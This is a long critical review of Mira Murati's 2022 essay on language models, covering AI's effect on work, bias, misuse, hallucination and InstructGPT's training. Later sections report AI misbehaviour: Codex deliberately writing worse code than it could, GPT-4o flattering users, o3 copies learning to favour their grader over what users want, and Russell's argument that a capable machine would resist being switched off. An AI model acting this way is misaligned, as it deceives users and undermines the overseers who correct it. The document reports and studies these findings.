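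METR concluded that its figures probably understated the benefit and that developers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may also have discouraged some people from taking part. Murati's claim that the tools save programmers time looks right for 2026, though it was premature when she made it.

### What happens to employment

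Whether people keep their jobs depends on demand for their work as well as on how much time AI saves. Suppose designers complete 100 projects a month at ten hours each, and AI halves the time each one takes. Clients would have to order 200 projects a month to keep the designers equally busy. If lower prices bring in only 150, the work falls from 1,000 hours to 750. Murati doesn't discuss demand, though her conclusion about designers depends on it.

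The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly the tools have improved. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as product design, animation and architecture, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Much of this work goes well beyond rote tasks, so Murati's picture of designers supervising a team of assistants has become harder to defend. But a client still has to describe the job and notice when the result is bad, so the figure does not imply that 41.3% of freelancers will lose their work.

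Freelance designers had already felt some effect from much weaker tools. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied job posts on a large freelancing platform from 2021 to 2023. After image generators came out, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% compared with work that AI could do less easily. This is direct evidence against the claim that image models only relieve designers of chores, although job posts don't measure earnings and designers may have found work elsewhere.

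In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. By July of that year, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while that of older developers had held steady or grown. In the occupations most exposed to AI, young workers' employment fell 13% relative to the least exposed occupations, after the researchers accounted for changes that affected a whole firm. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks.

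Interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended over the same period, and technology firms may have responded by cutting junior posts first. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, to official records, and found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, and an average over all ages could hide losses among beginners. The American evidence is worrying for people starting out, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall AI caused, and neither study covers the agents of 2026.

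### Assistance as a choice

Brynjolfsson sets out the underlying problem in *The Turing Trap*, his essay in the same issue of *Dædalus*. Machines that imitate workers can replace them, and workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power and with it their share of the gains. People remain indispensable when machines instead let them do new things. He argues that researchers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to pursue replacement. The United States, for example, taxes income from capital more lightly than income from labour.

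Murati writes as if the tools will assist workers simply because they can. Brynjolfsson's account is more convincing, because the same model can help a designer or let a client do without one, and employers and clients choose which happens. It is hard to predict how machines will change cognitive work, however, because nobody has clearly defined it or worked out how to measure it, as Scott (2022) points out in another essay in the issue.

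Murati later dropped the blanket reassurance. At Dartmouth's engineering school in June 2024, she said that some creative jobs might go away, but "maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place". Short versions of the quotation omit her condition that this applied if the work they produced was not very good. The blog post *Mira Murati adds value?* (2024) notes that she did not name any jobs and that the discussion was about entertainment, where writers and actors had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI. After criticism, she wrote on X that she had meant repetitive work, such as producing metadata for search engines, and that AI could free people for higher-level creative thinking. This is close to the essay's argument, except that she now accepted that some jobs would go.

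When Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, the company said it would build systems that collaborate with people, instead of focusing only on fully autonomous ones. This is closer to Brynjolfsson's position, since it treats collaboration as something to design for. But a developer that makes a tool easier to work with can't stop customers from using it to employ fewer people.

### The five-year forecast and scientific papers

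Murati expected large models to become more competent over the five years to spring 2027, and to make possible applications that nobody could imagine in 2022. Models have clearly become more competent, but this was a safe prediction because she named no task or score, and much smaller progress would have satisfied it. Her prediction about applications can't be checked without a list of what people could imagine at the time.

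Her question about how long it would be "until machines are writing scientific papers" is more specific, and the answer was about three years. In spring 2025, a paper written by an AI system from Sakana AI passed peer review for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. Sakana had submitted three such papers and withdrew the accepted one before publication, as agreed with the organisers.

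Workshop papers are relatively easy to get accepted, but AI's mathematical results in 2026 were much more substantial. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

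Other results came from people and machines working together, which is closer to what Murati had in mind. On 2 December Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers, and Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents had done the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

She also wrote, without giving a source, that machines were already conducting "large sections of experiments autonomously". Better evidence for this now exists, at least in AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight research tasks while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. Those experiments run entirely on computers, so they are weak evidence of how soon AI could do the same in a chemistry or biology laboratory.

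## The risks the essay names and InstructGPT as its answer

Only a few paragraphs of Murati's essay discuss risks. Her remedy is InstructGPT, which she describes as more honest and harmless than GPT-3, though OpenAI's own tests support only part of that description.

### Bias

Murati explains bias with a hypothetical health care provider that trains a language model on the responses of patients from one demographic group. The model then serves a patient from another group badly. OpenAI had already measured bias in GPT-3 itself, although her example makes bias look like a customer's mistake in choosing data. For the GPT-3 paper, researchers gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. For 83% of them, GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a word for a man than a word for a woman. Adding "competent" before the occupation shifted the average further towards men.

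Medicine was a good choice of example, though. In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the description of who the patient was. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues tested something closer to Murati's example by changing how patients wrote. Typing errors, extra spaces and uncertain wording made models about 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to care for themselves at home, although the medical facts were the same.

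### Misinformation, spam and phishing

Murati lists misinformation, abuse of legal and governmental processes, spam and phishing as risks. She argues that a shortage of people to write the texts has held these activities back. Her list and reasoning closely follow section 6.1 of the GPT-3 paper, though she doesn't cite it at that point. The paper's list also includes fraudulent student essays and pretexting (inventing a story to win someone's trust).

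Murati leaves out OpenAI's assessment of how likely the harm was. Its researchers had monitored forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation, and since spring 2019 they had seen few experiments with language models and no successful use. Threat analysts told them that state-backed groups had not visibly changed their operations, partly because it was still hard to control what a model wrote. The researchers expected more interest once models became consistent and easy to steer. InstructGPT made GPT-3 easier to steer, so by this reasoning Murati's remedy removes an obstacle to the misuse she describes.

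Propagandists have since done roughly what she expected. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. After adopting it, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the old ones. Murati doesn't consider that a model might also persuade people in conversation. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate.

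Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025, but only about 14% of emails in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or business partner. Both numbers are approximate because they rely on a program that detects AI text. In a 2025 phishing test, the researcher Fred Heiding and Reuters sent chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link. The test had no human-written emails for comparison. In an earlier experiment by Heiding and colleagues with 101 people, automated emails and emails by human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, which suggests that fraudsters mainly gain by saving labour, as Murati argued.

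### Answering without knowing

Murati writes that language models "always generate an answer", even a nonsensical one, when they lack the information. Researchers call a confident but false or unsupported answer a hallucination. Murati doesn't explain why this happens, but in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace it to two stages of training.

In the first stage, the model learns from text that isn't labeled true or false. Suppose someone used the model to judge whether statements were valid, and half of them were. Kalai and colleagues prove that if there are many more ways to be wrong than right, the model's error rate when it writes will be at least about twice its error rate when it judges. A model that would misjudge 10% of the statements should therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it writes its own. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow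 patterns that a model can learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and costs nothing. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, proposes deducting points for errors. If an error costs c points, a guess that has probability p of being right is worth

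p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with three points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

By 2025 some models did decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, gives results for two models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put the older model first.

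Leading models still differ greatly. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. It also calculates how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and, for GPT-6.2 Astra, from a November 2026 article by the firm.

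| Model | Developer | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't know, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. A model that knows half the answers makes about 30 errors in 100 questions at a rate of 59%, and two at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon still had the best overall score on the test in October, ahead of Argon, so it must have known more of the answers.

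### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Murati says in one sentence that people trained InstructGPT by using reinforcement to amplify good results and inhibit undesired behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how the training worked. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token on a web page, but its users wanted it to follow instructions.

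OpenAI first paid contractors to write good answers to prompts. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors.

Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this was a quick way to collect comparisons. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. For each pair, the penalty during training was

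loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here r_better is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, r_worse is the score of the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.31. Training lowers the average loss, so the reward model learns to score answers as the contractors would rank them.

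In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 more customer prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what the contractors liked, and a language model that chases its score too hard can find answers that score well but are bad. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty:

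β log(P_new / P_old)

P_new is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, P_old is the probability that the model from the first step gives to the same answer, and β sets how much the difference between them matters. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original next-token training, because the new training had made the model worse at tasks such as translation. The two rounds of fine-tuning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

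OpenAI screened and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the rating. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and OpenAI usually had only one of them judge each comparison to save money. Murati calls the result a milestone towards AI systems that "do what humans want". Ouyang and colleagues are much more careful, saying that they aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group working under OpenAI's instructions, and that no system can suit everyone at once.

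### What the training changed

In 85% of comparisons, the raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found similar preferences among raters who had supplied none of the training data.

InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the supplied text, it added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also better at following a prompt to reply "I have no comment" if unsure. But it was easily misled. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts".

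The evidence for "harmless" is much weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but about as much without that instruction. When asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, which check whether a model assigns different probabilities to paired sentences, such as two that differ only in gender. Telling it to be respectful made its preferences stronger, although these did not clearly follow stereotypes.

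During training, OpenAI told the raters to put helpfulness to the user first, so InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps the model's greatest limitation, and warn that models that follow instructions better are easier to use for misinformation and abuse. Murati presents InstructGPT as the answer to the harms she lists, but it had not reduced bias and had probably made deliberate misuse easier.

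### Misalignment in Codex and later models

The essay also omits a finding from the Codex paper, which Murati co-authored. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt told it to write correct code. Codex had learned to continue text in the same style, and bugs in its training data tended to come with more bugs. The researchers called this misalignment rather than incompetence because the model could have done better. The gap grew with model size, which Murati presents only as an advantage, and the researchers warned that misalignment would probably get worse as systems improved.

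The Codex researchers also worried that a highly capable model trained on users' approval might write code that looked good even on careful inspection but did something harmful. This concern applies directly to InstructGPT. OpenAI had a milder problem with training on approval in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered its users. The company said a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

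In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI testing group Apollo Research, examined the problem more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run and taught each copy that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run were more likely to do what the grader favored. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how often released models behave this way. But it is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do whatever its grader favors, and InstructGPT's method depends on the score being a good substitute for what people want.

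OpenAI has also changed its idea of what models should do. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, its public document on how models should behave, around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A user's instructions are normally the best evidence of what the user wants, but OpenAI sets firm limits on what a model may do, and InstructGPT's training did not set such limits. Publishing these values doesn't establish that a model has learned them, and the o3 experiment is a reason to test whether it has.

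### Loss of control

Murati doesn't discuss whether people could lose control of AI, the main subject of another essay in the *Dædalus* issue, Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022). Russell argues that AI researchers have made a basic mistake by building machines that pursue fixed objectives, because people can't specify what they want completely and correctly. He adds that a sufficiently capable machine would act to stop anyone from interfering with its objective. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want and to keep learning it from their behaviour.

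This uncertainty would give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, and she stops the plan only if it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by letting her decide. The argument depends on the owner judging correctly, and Russell admits that people often act against their own preferences.

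InstructGPT partly implements Russell's proposal, since it learns what people prefer from their choices. But during reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to score higher on a fixed reward model, which is much like the fixed objective that Russell criticises.

In Murati's defence, she was writing a short essay for general readers about the models of the day, and GPT-3 had trouble keeping a long text coherent. The Codex researchers thought misaligned code was unlikely to do much harm yet. Russell also predicted the technology less accurately than Murati did. He thought AI would probably move back towards systems built on logic and probability over the coming decade, but the leading models of 2026 are still large neural networks. But Murati does look five years ahead and write about building "powerful AI systems", and she could have mentioned the Codex finding there.

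### How OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3

Murati also leaves out OpenAI's rules for who could use GPT-3 and how. She knew about them, since she is among the people thanked for feedback in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022). From June 2020 the company let outside developers use GPT-3 through an API, with the model running on OpenAI's own computers. It started with a private beta, reviewed what customers planned to build, and limited how much text they could generate. It had recently dropped the waiting list because it was more confident that it could detect misuse.

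OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation. It stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, but many were misusing it in other ways, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of outputs to prevent long misleading articles, but found this had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to think short posts spreading misleading content might be the greater risk. The company admitted that it had been slow to act where it had no clear policy, and that it had filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively because it first saw the model as a research project.

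In June 2022 OpenAI and two other developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, jointly issued recommendations titled *Best practices for deploying language models*. *Best practices* advises companies to ban harmful uses, enforce the ban through measures such as monitoring and application approval, and publish their models' known weaknesses. It also recommends good working conditions for the people who review model outputs. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who had labelled disturbing text for an OpenAI contractor took home less than $2 an hour.

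Ouyang and colleagues point out that an API lets a company restrict uses and cut off abusers, but it also makes the company the judge of what is acceptable and concentrates power in its hands.

### Murati's later views on regulation

Murati began calling for outside involvement soon after ChatGPT came out. In a February 2023 interview with *Time*, she said that OpenAI was a small group of people and needed much more input, including from regulators and governments. She thought it was not too early to involve them. That April she told the Associated Press that AI systems should be regulated, and rejected the charge that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4, saying it had spent six months on safety before the release.

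She also defended releasing systems in stages. When *The Wall Street Journal* asked her in March 2024 about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, she said that testers were still looking for weaknesses and that the company would not release anything if it lacked confidence about the effect on elections. OpenAI opened Sora to the public that December, a month after the US presidential election. These promises left the decision with the company, but in June 2026 she complained that AI lacked structural checks, which implies that companies' own judgement isn't enough.
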